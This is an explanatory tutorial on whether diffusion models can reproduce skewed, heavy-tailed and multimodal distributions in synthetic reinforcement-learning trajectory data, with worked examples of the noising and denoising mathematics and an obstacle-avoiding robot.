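# Diffusion models as generators of synthetic trajectory data: can they reproduce skewed and multimodal distributions?

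## Trajectory datasets and the shapes of their distributions

A diffusion model (in full, a denoising diffusion probabilistic model) is a neural network that turns random noise into something resembling its training data by removing a little noise at a time. These models are best known for generating images, but since 2022 they have also been trained on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent, such as a robot, car or video game character, acting in an environment. Researchers have used the generated trajectories to train other agents. Real trajectory data rarely follow a bell curve. People take different routes to the same place, most attempts at a hard task fail, and a few runs last far longer than the rest. Generated data that lose these patterns are a poor substitute for real data.

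### From a single step to a dataset

The terms state, action and reward come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. For example, suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a room from one wall to a finish line at the opposite wall, with a solid block in the way. The robot's *state* is its position: how far forward it has come, and how far left or right it is of the room's centre line. Its *action* is a pair of speeds, forwards and sideways, each between −1 and +1. Its *reward* is 1 for crossing the finish line and 0 at every other step. Hitting the block ends the attempt.

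A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It usually gives each action a in state s a probability π(a|s), so a robot in the same state may veer left on one run and right on the next. A *transition* is one step of experience, consisting of the state, action, reward and next state. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to generate transitions. Where episodes can end early, it adds a flag that is 1 if the episode stopped at that step and 0 otherwise. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a public library of trajectory datasets that keeps two separate flags, one for termination, which is a real ending such as a crash, and one for truncation, which means the run reached its time limit. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a crash will misjudge how much reward the robot could still have earned.

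A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states, actions and usually rewards from one run. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards, often discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ just below 1. With discounting, a quick crossing has a higher return than a slow one.

Because chance enters at several points, a policy produces a distribution over trajectories. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory τ as a product:

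p(τ) = d₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A generative model has to learn p(τ), or part of it, from recorded samples alone, without being given the separate factors.

In *online* reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own data by acting, improving its policy, then acting again with the new one. Many algorithms keep old transitions in a *replay buffer* and continue learning from them, so the buffer accumulates data from every policy the agent has had. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent must find a good policy from a fixed dataset, without acting. Researchers call whatever collected the data the *behaviour policy*. The term is broad, and *Learning from the Test* (2026) applies it to random exploration, hand-written rules,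 expert demonstrations and previously trained agents.

The simplest way to use such a dataset is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to output the recorded action for each recorded state. Training doesn't use rewards, so the network copies bad driving as faithfully as good. It also drifts, because small mistakes carry the agent into states that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger ones (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*).

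### Modes, skewness and heavy tails

A *mode* is a peak of a probability distribution. If some drivers steer the robot to the left of the block and others to the right, the positions where their paths pass the block form two clusters, each with its own peak. For whole trajectories, which may consist of hundreds of numbers, researchers use the word more loosely to mean a distinct way of doing the task, such as taking the left-hand route. The *mode weight* is the share of probability in one mode.

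In *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) distinguish two levels of multimodality: several likely actions in the same state, and several kinds of behaviour across whole runs. The true action probabilities are unknown in most tasks, so they count behaviours instead.

*Skewness* measures how lopsided a distribution is. For a quantity X with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

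skewness = E[(X − μ)³] / σ³

where E stands for the average over the distribution. Cubing keeps the sign, so values far above the mean push skewness up and values far below push it down. Dividing by σ³ removes the units. A bell curve has skewness 0. Zero does not prove symmetry, though, since a long thin tail on one side can cancel a short thick one on the other.

Unlike skewness, a *heavy tail* describes how slowly the probability of extreme values falls. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls only as a power of their size, so P(X > x) is roughly C/x^α for large x. With α = 3, doubling any large x divides this probability by about eight. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, P(X > x) = e^(−x), so going from x = 10 to x = 20 divides it by about 22,000. The exponential therefore has no power-law tail, although its skewness is 2. Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom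 is symmetric, with skewness 0, but has heavy tails with α = 4. When α is 3 or less, the average in the skewness formula does not converge, and a skewness computed from data mostly reflects the largest value in the sample.

Imbalance between modes is a third property, and it is easy to confuse with skewness because it also changes the skewness coefficient. Suppose 70% of paths pass the block at −2 and 30% at +2. The skewness of the passing position is then about 0.87, even though each cluster is symmetric and has no notable tail. With an even split, the skewness drops to 0, although both routes are still there. A generator could match the 0.87 with a single asymmetric peak and lose the second route, so anyone checking synthetic data has to examine the modes separately.

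### How collection produces these shapes

Most trajectory datasets pool data from several policies. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the standard collection of simulated datasets for offline reinforcement learning, does this deliberately. For its walking and running robots, the "medium" data come from a policy whose training was stopped early, the "medium-replay" data are the replay buffer up to that point, and the "medium-expert" data mix equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour. These differences show in the distributions of returns. The histograms in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) have two peaks for medium-expert datasets and a wide spread of mostly low returns for medium-replay datasets. *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2022) also reports that the returns in two of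 the medium-replay datasets concentrate on extremely low values.

The product formula for p(τ) needs an adjustment for pooled data. If one driver always goes left and another always goes right, the dataset follows a weighted sum of two trajectory distributions, one for each driver. Averaging the drivers into a single policy that chooses again at every step would make the robot switch between left and right in front of the block, which neither driver did. A similar problem arises with planners that keep track of the waypoints they have passed, as in D4RL's maze datasets, because the next action depends on more than the current state.

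Human demonstrators add further variety. Jia and colleagues recorded several people steering a simulated robot arm past six obstacles to a finish line, a task with 24 successful routes. *DIA* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that humans sometimes pass each obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The 96 demonstrations contain exactly four of each route because the designers wanted equal mode weights. This makes testing easier, but most real-world data is not so balanced. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) generates unbalanced versions to test whether a model can reproduce particular proportions.

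Returns are skewed when success is rare. If a run earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the skewness of the return is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)). This is 2.7 for one success in ten and 9.8 for one in a hundred. The distribution still has no heavy tail, because no return can exceed 1. Small samples hide this skew. With one success in a hundred, a set of 20 runs has a more than 80% chance of containing no successes, which would leave a model no examples of the rare mode to learn from.

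The proportions also affect what agents learn from the data. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, studied datasets with mostly poor trajectories and a few good ones. They found that leading offline algorithms stayed too close to the poor majority, and that sampling high-return trajectories more often during training helped considerably. This changed the mode weights but not the trajectories themselves. A generator that gets the weights wrong makes the same kind of change by accident.

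Early termination changes the distribution of trajectory lengths, so a mode's share of the data depends on whether one counts trajectories or transitions. If half of a robot's runs crash after 20 steps and half finish after 80, crashes make up half the trajectories but only a fifth of the transitions. A model of single transitions and a model of whole trajectories would therefore correctly learn different mode weights from the same data. The termination flag is even more unbalanced, because it equals 1 at most once per run.

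Episode lengths cannot be negative, so their distribution can have a long tail only on the right. If a policy has a 5% chance of crashing at every step, its episode lengths follow a geometric distribution, the discrete counterpart of the exponential, with a skewness of about 2. If episodes are also limited to 40 steps, about 13% of them reach the limit. This creates a second peak that is unrelated to the robot's behavior, and the limit also rules out a heavy tail.

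Actions have upper and lower limits, and Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* that trained policies often chose the extremes even when they were free to choose any value in between. In many such tasks, if the reward doesn't penalise effort, the best action maximises a linear function of the action, which is highest at one of the limits. A penalty on the square of the action generally removes the effect, and physical robots have reason to avoid extreme actions because real motors wear out. In simulated data, however, the histogram of an action may consist of two spikes at −1 and +1 with little in between. A smooth bell curve fits this shape poorly because it places probability beyond the limits and in the middle.

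### The obstacle example

In the room example, the block fills the sideways positions from −1 to 1. In the recorded data, 70% of paths pass it at −2 and 30% pass it at +2. A model has to predict from the starting state where the next path will pass.

The usual way to train a network on numbers is to minimise the squared error, the average squared distance between its prediction and the recorded value. For a prediction m that average is

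0.7 × (m + 2)² + 0.3 × (m − 2)²

The mean squared error is smallest, at 3.36, when m = 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.8. This position is inside the block, so the prediction with the lowest error is a crash. Predicting −2, the route most drivers took, gives an error of 4.8, and predicting +2 gives 11.2.

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed that the expected squared error has two parts: the squared gap between the prediction and the average of the targets for that input, and the spread of the targets around their average. Training can change only the first part, so even a flexible network with plenty of data ends up predicting the average, and the average of several correct values "is not necessarily itself a correct value" (Bishop, 1994).

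This failure also appears in practice. In a small test in *ABC* (2022), a paper on imitation learning, the targets came from a distribution with modes at −1 and 1, and behaviour cloning predicted −0.07. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, describe the same difficulty for a car at a junction where some drivers turn left and others right. They add that a real network, being finite, may settle on one mode instead of the average. That would keep the robot from crashing, but the model would not produce the other route. Training on absolute error has much the same result here, because the best prediction becomes the median, −2, and the model leaves out the 30% who went right.

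Predicting a spread as well as a centre does not solve the problem if the model is a single Gaussian, or bell curve. Fitted to the passing positions, the Gaussian has mean −0.8 and standard deviation 1.83. Its peak is still inside the block, as are about 38% of its samples, although none of the data are. Bishop pointed out that least squares does not distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same mean and variance, such as one with two separate routes. He proposed a network that outputs the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussians. Two would be enough for the robot, but for whole trajectories somebody has to decide how many to use, and the number of combinations of routes, speeds and endings grows quickly. Diffusion models do not need this number in advance, which is one reason robotics researchers adopted diffusion policies, networks that generate a short sequence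 of actions by denoising.

### Why generate trajectories, and what to ask of them

Collecting real trajectories is often expensive, as in robotics, education and medicine, and sometimes dangerous, as in medicine and self-driving cars. Levine and colleagues give these as the main reasons for learning offline, and they apply equally to generating synthetic data. Privacy is another reason to generate it, because hospital records and logs of people's movements contain behaviour an agent could learn from, but their owners often cannot share them. Synthetic data from a good generator could enlarge a small dataset or replace a private one, though a model that memorises its training records would reveal them.

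A generator can be judged by whether it reproduces the distribution, including its modes, their weights, its skewness and its tails, and by whether agents trained on its samples do well. Lu and colleagues tested for both, comparing the statistics of synthetic and real transitions and then training agents on synthetic copies of D4RL datasets. Success on one test does not guarantee success on the other. In the room, a generator that dropped the right-hand route could still train a robot that reaches the finish line every time. Another generator could match the histogram of each variable but pair positions with the wrong actions, and a robot trained on its samples would drive into the block.

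## How a diffusion model is trained and sampled

The method comes from statistical physics. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) gradually destroyed the structure in a dataset by adding noise, then trained a model to restore it. They tested it on a two-dimensional spiral, handwritten digits and small photographs. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) simplified the training in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* and produced images that matched or beat those of most other generators of the time. Trajectory generators use their version or a later reformulation of it.

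### Adding noise

Let x₀ be one training example, written as a list of numbers. For the robot in the room it could be a single number, the sideways position at which a path passes the block. The noising process has K steps. Step k shrinks the current values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) × xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ × (fresh standard normal noise)

The numbers β₁, …, β_K lie between 0 and 1 and make up the noise schedule. The index k counts noising steps, while t still counts the time steps of a trajectory. Shrinking xₖ₋₁ keeps the scale steady, because if xₖ₋₁ has variance 1, then xₖ has variance (1 − βₖ) + βₖ = 1.

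Training doesn't have to run these steps one by one. Write αₖ = 1 − βₖ, and let ᾱₖ be the product α₁ × α₂ × … × αₖ. After two steps, x₂ contains two independent pieces of noise, with variances α₂(1 − α₁) and 1 − α₂, which add up to 1 − α₁α₂. The same cancellation happens at every later step, and a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so

xₖ = √ᾱₖ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) × ε

where ε is a single draw of standard normal noise with the same shape as x₀. One line of arithmetic therefore takes a clean example to any noise level.

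Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with βₖ rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. At the last step √ᾱₖ is about 0.006, so x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise plus about 0.6% of the original value. A sampler can therefore start from pure noise.

### Reversing one step

Generating data means going the other way, from xₖ to xₖ₋₁. This would be easy if x₀ were known. The closed form says where xₖ₋₁ should lie given x₀, the noising rule says which values of xₖ₋₁ could have led to xₖ, and both statements are Gaussian. Multiplying them gives another Gaussian, whose inverse variance is the sum of the two inverse variances. Its mean and variance are

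mean = [√ᾱₖ₋₁ βₖ / (1 − ᾱₖ)] × x₀ + [√αₖ (1 − ᾱₖ₋₁) / (1 − ᾱₖ)] × xₖ

vₖ = βₖ (1 − ᾱₖ₋₁) / (1 − ᾱₖ)

The mean is a weighted combination of the clean example x₀ and the current noisy example xₖ. During generation, x₀ is unknown, so the model instead uses a Gaussian whose mean is computed by a neural network from only xₖ and k.

A single Gaussian can model each reverse step, even though the true distribution of xₖ₋₁ given xₖ depends on the entire dataset. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues relied on a classical result that when the noising steps of a diffusion process are small enough, the reverse steps are also Gaussian, whatever smooth distribution the data came from. Early models needed so many steps because each one had to be small.

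### From likelihood to predicted noise

Ideally, training would choose the network that gives the recorded data the highest probability. Let q stand for the noising process and p for the model. Computing p(x₀) directly would mean adding up every noisy path that could end at x₀, which is impractical. Ho and colleagues minimise an upper bound on its negative logarithm instead:

−log p(x₀) ≤ E[ log( q(x₁, …, x_K | x₀) / p(x₀, x₁, …, x_K) ) ]

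where E averages over noisy versions of x₀. This is the *variational bound*, and it follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.

Both q and p are products over steps, so the bound splits into a sum. One term measures how far x_K is from pure noise and has no trainable parameters. Another is −log p(x₀|x₁), for the last denoising step. Each remaining term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical, between the Gaussian of the previous subsection, which uses the true x₀, and the model's Gaussian. For Gaussians with the same fixed variance v, this divergence equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2v, so fitting a complicated distribution becomes a series of squared-error problems.

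One substitution remains. Solving the closed form for x₀ and putting the result into the formula for the mean gives

mean = (1/√αₖ) × [xₖ − (βₖ/√(1 − ᾱₖ)) × ε]

The network already receives xₖ, and the schedule supplies the coefficients, so the only unknown is ε. The network can therefore output an estimate of the noise, ε̂(xₖ, k), and its term in the bound becomes

[βₖ² / (2vαₖ(1 − ᾱₖ))] × ‖ε − ε̂(xₖ, k)‖²

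where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over all the numbers in the example.

Ho and colleagues then dropped the factor in front. If v = βₖ, that factor falls from 0.5 at the first step to 0.01 at the last, so the full bound puts heavy weight on removing tiny amounts of noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, dropping the factor improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better). The bound got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per number. The loss that gives the best-looking samples is therefore slightly different from the one that gives the data the highest probability, which matters to anyone who needs accurate proportions. With an unlimited network the factor would make no difference, because the best prediction at one noise level doesn't depend on the others. A real network has limited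 capacity, and the factor affects how the network divides that capacity among noise levels.

### The training and sampling loops

Training repeats five operations until the loss stops improving:

1. Draw an example x₀ from the dataset.
2. Draw a step k uniformly from 1 to K.
3. Draw standard normal noise ε.
4. Compute xₖ = √ᾱₖ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) × ε.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce ‖ε − ε̂(xₖ, k)‖².

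Sampling uses the finished network K times:

1. Draw x_K from a standard normal distribution.
2. For k = K, K − 1, …, 1, draw standard normal noise z (or set z = 0 when k = 1) and compute xₖ₋₁ = (1/√αₖ) × [xₖ − (βₖ/√(1 − ᾱₖ)) × ε̂(xₖ, k)] + √vₖ × z.
3. Return x₀.

The same network is used at every step, with k as an extra input. Ho and colleagues also tried βₖ as the variance of the added noise, in place of vₖ, and got similar results. The variance vₖ is exactly right if all the data sit at one point, and βₖ is right if the data are standard normal, while real datasets fall between these two cases.

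*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) explains that each pass through the loop is equivalent to predicting the clean example and then drawing xₖ₋₁ from the Gaussian that this prediction implies. Each pass moves the sample a little towards the current prediction and adds some noise. The network then makes a new prediction, so early predictions can be revised.

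### The denoiser and the score

A network trained on squared error predicts an average, which is how the robot in the room ended up inside the block. The same is true of a diffusion model. Its best possible denoiser is the conditional mean

D(x; σ) = E[x₀ | x]

which is the average of all the clean examples that could have produced the noisy input x, each weighted by how likely it is to have done so. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, in a convention where noise is simply added to the data without shrinking them. To convert from the earlier notation, divide xₖ by √ᾱₖ and set σ = √((1 − ᾱₖ)/ᾱₖ). The difference from ordinary regression is that the sampler uses each average only to choose the direction of a small step, and at low noise the average covers only examples close to x.

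The conditional mean also gives the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density. That density is a blurred copy of the data distribution, with a Gaussian of width σ around every clean example y. At the point x, the gradient of one such Gaussian is the Gaussian itself multiplied by (y − x)/σ². Averaging over the dataset and dividing by the total density gives

∇ log q(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

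The score points from the noisy input towards the average clean example, and its magnitude is larger when there is less noise. In the notation of the training loop, the score at xₖ equals −ε̂(xₖ, k)/√(1 − ᾱₖ). A network's prediction of noise, clean data or the score can therefore be converted into either of the others with some rescaling.

The score is more practical to model than the density. A density must integrate to 1 over all possible trajectories, and the normalizing constant that ensures this is usually infeasible to compute. The constant is the same for every trajectory, so it disappears from the score, which is the gradient of the log density.

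### One step with numbers

Rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the two passing positions in the room, −2 and +2, become about −0.65 and 1.53. Take a left-hand path, x₀ = −0.65, and a step with βₖ = 0.1 and ᾱₖ = 0.64, so that √ᾱₖ = 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱₖ) = 0.6. If the noise drawn is ε = 0.5, the noisy value is

xₖ = 0.8 × (−0.65) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.22

Suppose the network outputs ε̂ = 0.43. The squared error is (0.5 − 0.43)² = 0.0049. The output implies a clean value of (−0.22 − 0.6 × 0.43)/0.8 = −0.60, which is about −1.9 in the room. A perfectly trained network would give almost the same answer, because the roughly 3% chance that −0.22 came from a right-hand path pulls the average clean value slightly to the right.

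The denoising step then computes

mean = (1/√0.9) × [−0.22 − (0.1/0.6) × 0.43] = −0.31

and adds noise with standard deviation √vₖ = 0.28. If z = −1, the result is xₖ₋₁ = −0.59. If z = 1, it is −0.03. The mean has moved only part of the way to −0.60, and the random part is large enough to send different samples in different directions while the noise level is still high.

### Stochastic and deterministic samplers

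Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the number of steps go to infinity. The noising chain becomes a continuous process in which u runs from 0 (clean data) to 1 (almost pure noise), and β(u) is the rate of noising:

dx = −½β(u) x du + √β(u) dw

The term dw stands for the random jolts of Brownian motion. A theorem from 1982 says that such a process can also run backwards, provided one knows the score at every u. Going from u = 1 to u = 0, the reverse process is

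dx = −½β(u) [x + 2 × score] du + √β(u) dw

The sampling loop of Ho and colleagues amounts to one way of solving this equation in finite steps.

There is also a deterministic version, the *probability-flow* equation:

dx = −½β(u) [x + score] du

The probability flow ODE has half the score term of the reverse-time SDE and no added noise, so the starting noise alone determines the result. Individual paths differ considerably between the two equations, but with the exact score the distribution of x is the same at every u, so in principle either can give the right mode weights.

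In practice the network estimates the score imperfectly, and *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) treats the stochastic and deterministic versions as two separate probability models. The choice of sampler can then affect the results. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues obtained an FID of 3.24 with 1,000 stochastic steps and 3.59 with 1,000 deterministic ones. With another noising process, which adds noise without shrinking the data, the FID was 4.98 for the stochastic sampler and 15.41 for the deterministic one.

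Many trajectory generators use the formulation of Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. They add noise without shrinking the data and use σ itself as the clock. The deterministic equation becomes

dx/dσ = (x − D(x; σ)) / σ

To go from noise level σ to a lower level σ′, the simplest solver computes

x′ = D(x; σ) + (σ′/σ) × (x − D(x; σ))

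so halving the noise level halves the distance to the predicted clean example. In the numerical example, the noisy value is −0.22/0.8 = −0.275 on this scale, with σ = 0.75. A deterministic step to the next level, σ′ = 0.64, moves it to −0.32, still heading for −0.60.

This simple solver assumes that the prediction D stays the same throughout the step. Karras and colleagues therefore evaluate the network again at the new point and redo the step with the average of the two slopes, a technique called Heun's method. They also space the noise levels unevenly between 80 and 0.002. About 40% of the levels lie below σ = 1, the lowest eightieth of the range, because errors close to the clean data harmed the samples most. These changes cut the number of network evaluations by a factor of between 3 and 300 compared with the original deterministic samplers of three earlier models.

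Karras and colleagues' stochastic sampler first adds a little noise, raising σ, and then takes a deterministic step to a σ below the original level. The added noise helps to correct mistakes from earlier steps, but too much of it gradually removed detail from their images. They did not see this loss with an exact denoiser, and they suspected that trained denoisers remove slightly too much noise because squared error pulls predictions towards the mean. They partly compensated by making the added noise slightly stronger than the theory requires. A denoiser with this bias would also tend to make distributions too narrow, which would be a concern for anyone studying tails, but Karras and colleagues did not measure tails.

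With improved training, adding any amount of noise during sampling made CIFAR-10 samples worse, but some added noise still helped on the more varied ImageNet photographs. The best settings had to be searched for separately for each model, so settings tuned on photographs may not suit robot data.

Training also changes, so that the network receives inputs rescaled to variance 1 and its output is blended with the noisy input in proportions that depend on σ. When there is little noise, the denoiser mostly returns its input, with a small correction from the network. When there is a lot of noise, the network predicts the clean example almost directly. Training concentrates on intermediate noise levels, with about two thirds of the draws between σ = 0.09 and σ = 1, because lower levels contain too little noise to matter and at much higher levels the best prediction is close to the average of the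 dataset.

### Trajectories as model inputs

The description so far applies whatever the numbers in x₀ represent. Chen and colleagues divide the uses of diffusion models in offline reinforcement learning into policies, planners and data synthesisers, and x₀ is laid out differently in each.

Lu and colleagues join all the parts of a transition, including any termination flag, into a single vector. The vector has 8 entries (2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1) for the room robot and 42 for D4RL's simulated two-legged walker. They use the stochastic sampler of Karras and colleagues with 128 steps and the settings tuned for ImageNet. Generating 100,000 transitions took about 90 seconds on one graphics processor.

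Before training, each continuous variable is shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Otherwise the same noise would obscure a joint angle measured in fractions of a radian and barely change a speed in the hundreds. Shifting and scaling do not alter skewness or the number of modes, and undoing them after sampling restores the original units.

The termination flag is harder because it can only be 0 or 1, while the model generates continuous numbers. Lu and colleagues leave the flag unscaled and round the generated value at 0.5. In the walker's expert dataset, only about one transition in a million ends an episode, so normalising the flag would place its rare 1s about 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. But without scaling, a denoiser that always outputs 0 for the flag has an average squared error of about one millionth on that entry, so the loss does little to train the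 model to predict when episodes end.

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced the other main layout with a model named Diffuser. Its x₀ is a two-dimensional array with one column per time step and one row per state or action variable:

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | … | t = H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward position | 0.0 | 0.1 | … | 5.0 |
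| sideways position | 0.0 | −0.1 | … | −1.2 |
| forward speed | 0.8 | 0.8 | … | 0.9 |
| sideways speed | −0.6 | −0.6 | … | 0.2 |

The room robot's numbers are invented. Diffuser's array leaves out rewards, and a separate network predicts the return. The arrays covered 32 time steps for D4RL's walking and running robots, 128 for stacking blocks and up to 384 for the largest maze. Diffuser needed only 20 denoising steps for the walking and running robots and 100 for the blocks. It controlled them about equally well whether it predicted the noise or the clean trajectory.

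Newer generators combine this layout with the later samplers. For instance, *CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) generates joint trajectories for several cooperating agents using the deterministic equation of Karras and colleagues.

### Fixing the start state and adding labels

A planner needs trajectories that begin where the robot is now. To generate them, Diffuser uses *inpainting*, a technique from image editing that fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. The sampler starts with an array of noise and, after every denoising step, overwrites the first state with the robot's actual state. In the mazes, it also overwrites the last state with the goal. The network fills in the rest of the array.

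This requires no retraining, but it only approximates the conditional distribution. Until the final step, the network receives a clean start state attached to a noisy remainder, whereas the noising process adds noise to the whole array. Overwriting an entry also doesn't make its neighbours consistent with it. The network has to adjust them over the following steps, and if there are few steps, the trajectory may jump next to the fixed state.

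To condition on a property of the whole trajectory, such as which driver produced it or how high its return was, one can give the network a label y as an extra input. The usual recipe, which Hedman and colleagues summarise, removes the label at random during training, so that one network learns the scores both with and without it. At sampling time the two are combined:

(1 + w) × (score with label) − w × (score without label)

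With w = 0, this samples from the labelled part of the data. A larger w adds guidance, which makes samples fit the label more closely but reduces their variety.

### The choice of network

A transition has no time axis, so Lu and colleagues use a plain residual network, in which a shortcut adds each layer's input to its output. The default has six layers and about six million weights. They report that both depth and shortcuts helped, but their figures support only the claim about depth. On one D4RL dataset, agents trained on samples from six-layer networks scored 101.1 with shortcuts and 100.4 without, and scores varied by 7 to 11 points between runs. With two-layer networks, agents scored 78.5 with shortcuts and 86.8 without.

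Diffuser uses a *U-Net*, a network that compresses its input in stages and then expands it, with links between matching stages. Its convolutions apply the same small set of weights at every time step. This suits a trajectory, because the laws of motion are the same at step 10 as at step 50. A convolution across the variables would make little sense, since their order is arbitrary. The user can also generate longer or shorter trajectories with the same network just by changing the width of the initial noise.

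Convolutions mainly connect nearby time steps, but choosing the left-hand route involves every column of the array, so the columns have to become consistent with each other over many denoising steps. As a side effect, Diffuser can join pieces of different trajectories. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by switching from one path to another where they crossed. This is useful for planning, because the best route may combine parts of several recorded ones, but it is an error when the goal is to copy a dataset.

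A *transformer* compares every time step with every other in a single pass, so it can link the beginning and end of a run directly. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of time steps. The network also has to learn from data that neighbouring steps are related, whereas a convolution has this built in.

### Whole trajectories or one step at a time

The traditional way to generate a trajectory is to train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then apply it repeatedly. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors compound, as in behaviour cloning. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 0.01, and the dynamics enlarge any existing error by 5% per step. After 100 steps the total error is about 26, compared with 1 if the errors only added up.

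Diffuser generates all the time steps together, and its training loss covers the whole trajectory. During sampling, an early state can still change in response to a later one, which is impossible when a model produces states in order. This resembles how people plan, since the first move often depends on where the route has to end.

In D4RL's mazes, where reaching the goal can take hundreds of steps, Diffuser scored 119.5 on average, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score. The best of the earlier offline algorithms that Janner and colleagues tested scored 47.0. Most of the difficulty lay in searching for a long route, since a conventional planner with access to the true dynamics, and therefore no prediction errors, scored only 16.2. That score is also evidence against attributing Diffuser's advantage to the absence of compounding errors.

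Janner and colleagues also tried Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside a conventional planner. It did no better than random. They concluded that its strength came from combining modelling with planning, not from more accurate predictions. Good maze scores are therefore weak evidence that the generated trajectories follow the distribution of the recorded ones.

When a model generates whole trajectories, the array format does not guarantee that each state follows from the previous state and action, so a robot in a sampled trajectory can drift sideways while its recorded sideways speed is zero. The model also has to learn many more numbers at once from fewer independent examples, because a million transitions may come from only a thousand runs.

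Generating single transitions, as Lu and colleagues do, avoids compounding errors because the model never uses one sample to generate the next. Single transitions are enough for many reinforcement learning algorithms, because these learn from transitions in random order. But separate transitions don't record which ones belonged to the same run, so they can show that robots were on both sides of the block, but not whether any robot switched sides on the way.

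## Why many Gaussian steps can produce peaks and skew

The sampler starts from Gaussian noise and draws every step from a Gaussian, but the result can still have several peaks or be skewed, because the mean of each step comes from a neural network, which can compute a nonlinear function of the current point. If the mean were a linear function, the result would be Gaussian, because a linear function of a Gaussian variable plus independent Gaussian noise is again Gaussian.

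Two Gaussian draws are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first draw, x₁, comes from a standard normal distribution. The second draw comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, whose mean is −2 if x₁ is below 0.524, which happens 70% of the time, and +2 otherwise. Although both draws are Gaussian, the results over many repetitions form two narrow peaks with weights of 70% and 30%, like the passing positions in the room.

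Smoother functions produce smoother distributions. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues pointed out that a diffusion process exists for any smooth target distribution, so a long enough chain can capture data "of arbitrary form". But the function is hard to learn. A network trained on squared error would not learn the jump at 0.524, because its best prediction from pure noise is the average position, −0.8, so the curve has to develop gradually as the noise falls.

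### The two routes around the block

Suppose the paths on each side of the block now vary slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It is easiest to keep positions in the room's own units and add noise of standard deviation σ without shrinking them. The noise widens each peak but leaves its weight alone, so the noisy density is

q(x; σ) = 0.7 × N(x; −2, v) + 0.3 × N(x; 2, v), with v = 0.01 + σ²

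where N(x; m, v) is the Gaussian density with mean m and variance v. Given a noisy value x, Bayes' rule gives the probability r(x) that it came from a right-hand path. The terms in x² cancel, leaving

r(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.85 − 4x/v))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant 0.85 is log(0.7/0.3), the prior log-odds of the left-hand route. The steepness depends on 4/v, so the curve is almost flat when there is a lot of noise and almost a step when there is little.

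If the route were known, the best estimate of the clean position would be the centre of that route plus a small correction towards x. The denoiser averages the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities:

D(x; σ) = (1 − r(x)) × [−2 + (0.01/v)(x + 2)] + r(x) × [2 + (0.01/v)(x − 2)]

| Noise level | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
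| σ = 2 | −1.92 | −1.45 | −0.80 | 0.15 | 1.58 |
| σ = 0.5 | −2.04 | −1.96 | −0.77 | 1.96 | 2.04 |

At σ = 80 the prediction barely depends on the input. Noisy values of −80 and +80 give predictions of −0.84 and −0.76. At σ = 0.5 the denoiser predicts a value close to one of the two routes, except near x = 0, where it still predicts a crash. Hardly any samples are there by then, because the noisy density at 0 is about 0.07% of its value at the left-hand peak.

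The deterministic step from the previous section moves two neighbouring samples closer together where D rises more slowly than x, and further apart where D rises faster. At high noise D is flat, so all the samples draw together. Once σ falls below about 2, D starts to rise faster than x around x = 0.85, where the routes are equally likely. Samples on either side of that point then move apart, which opens the gap.

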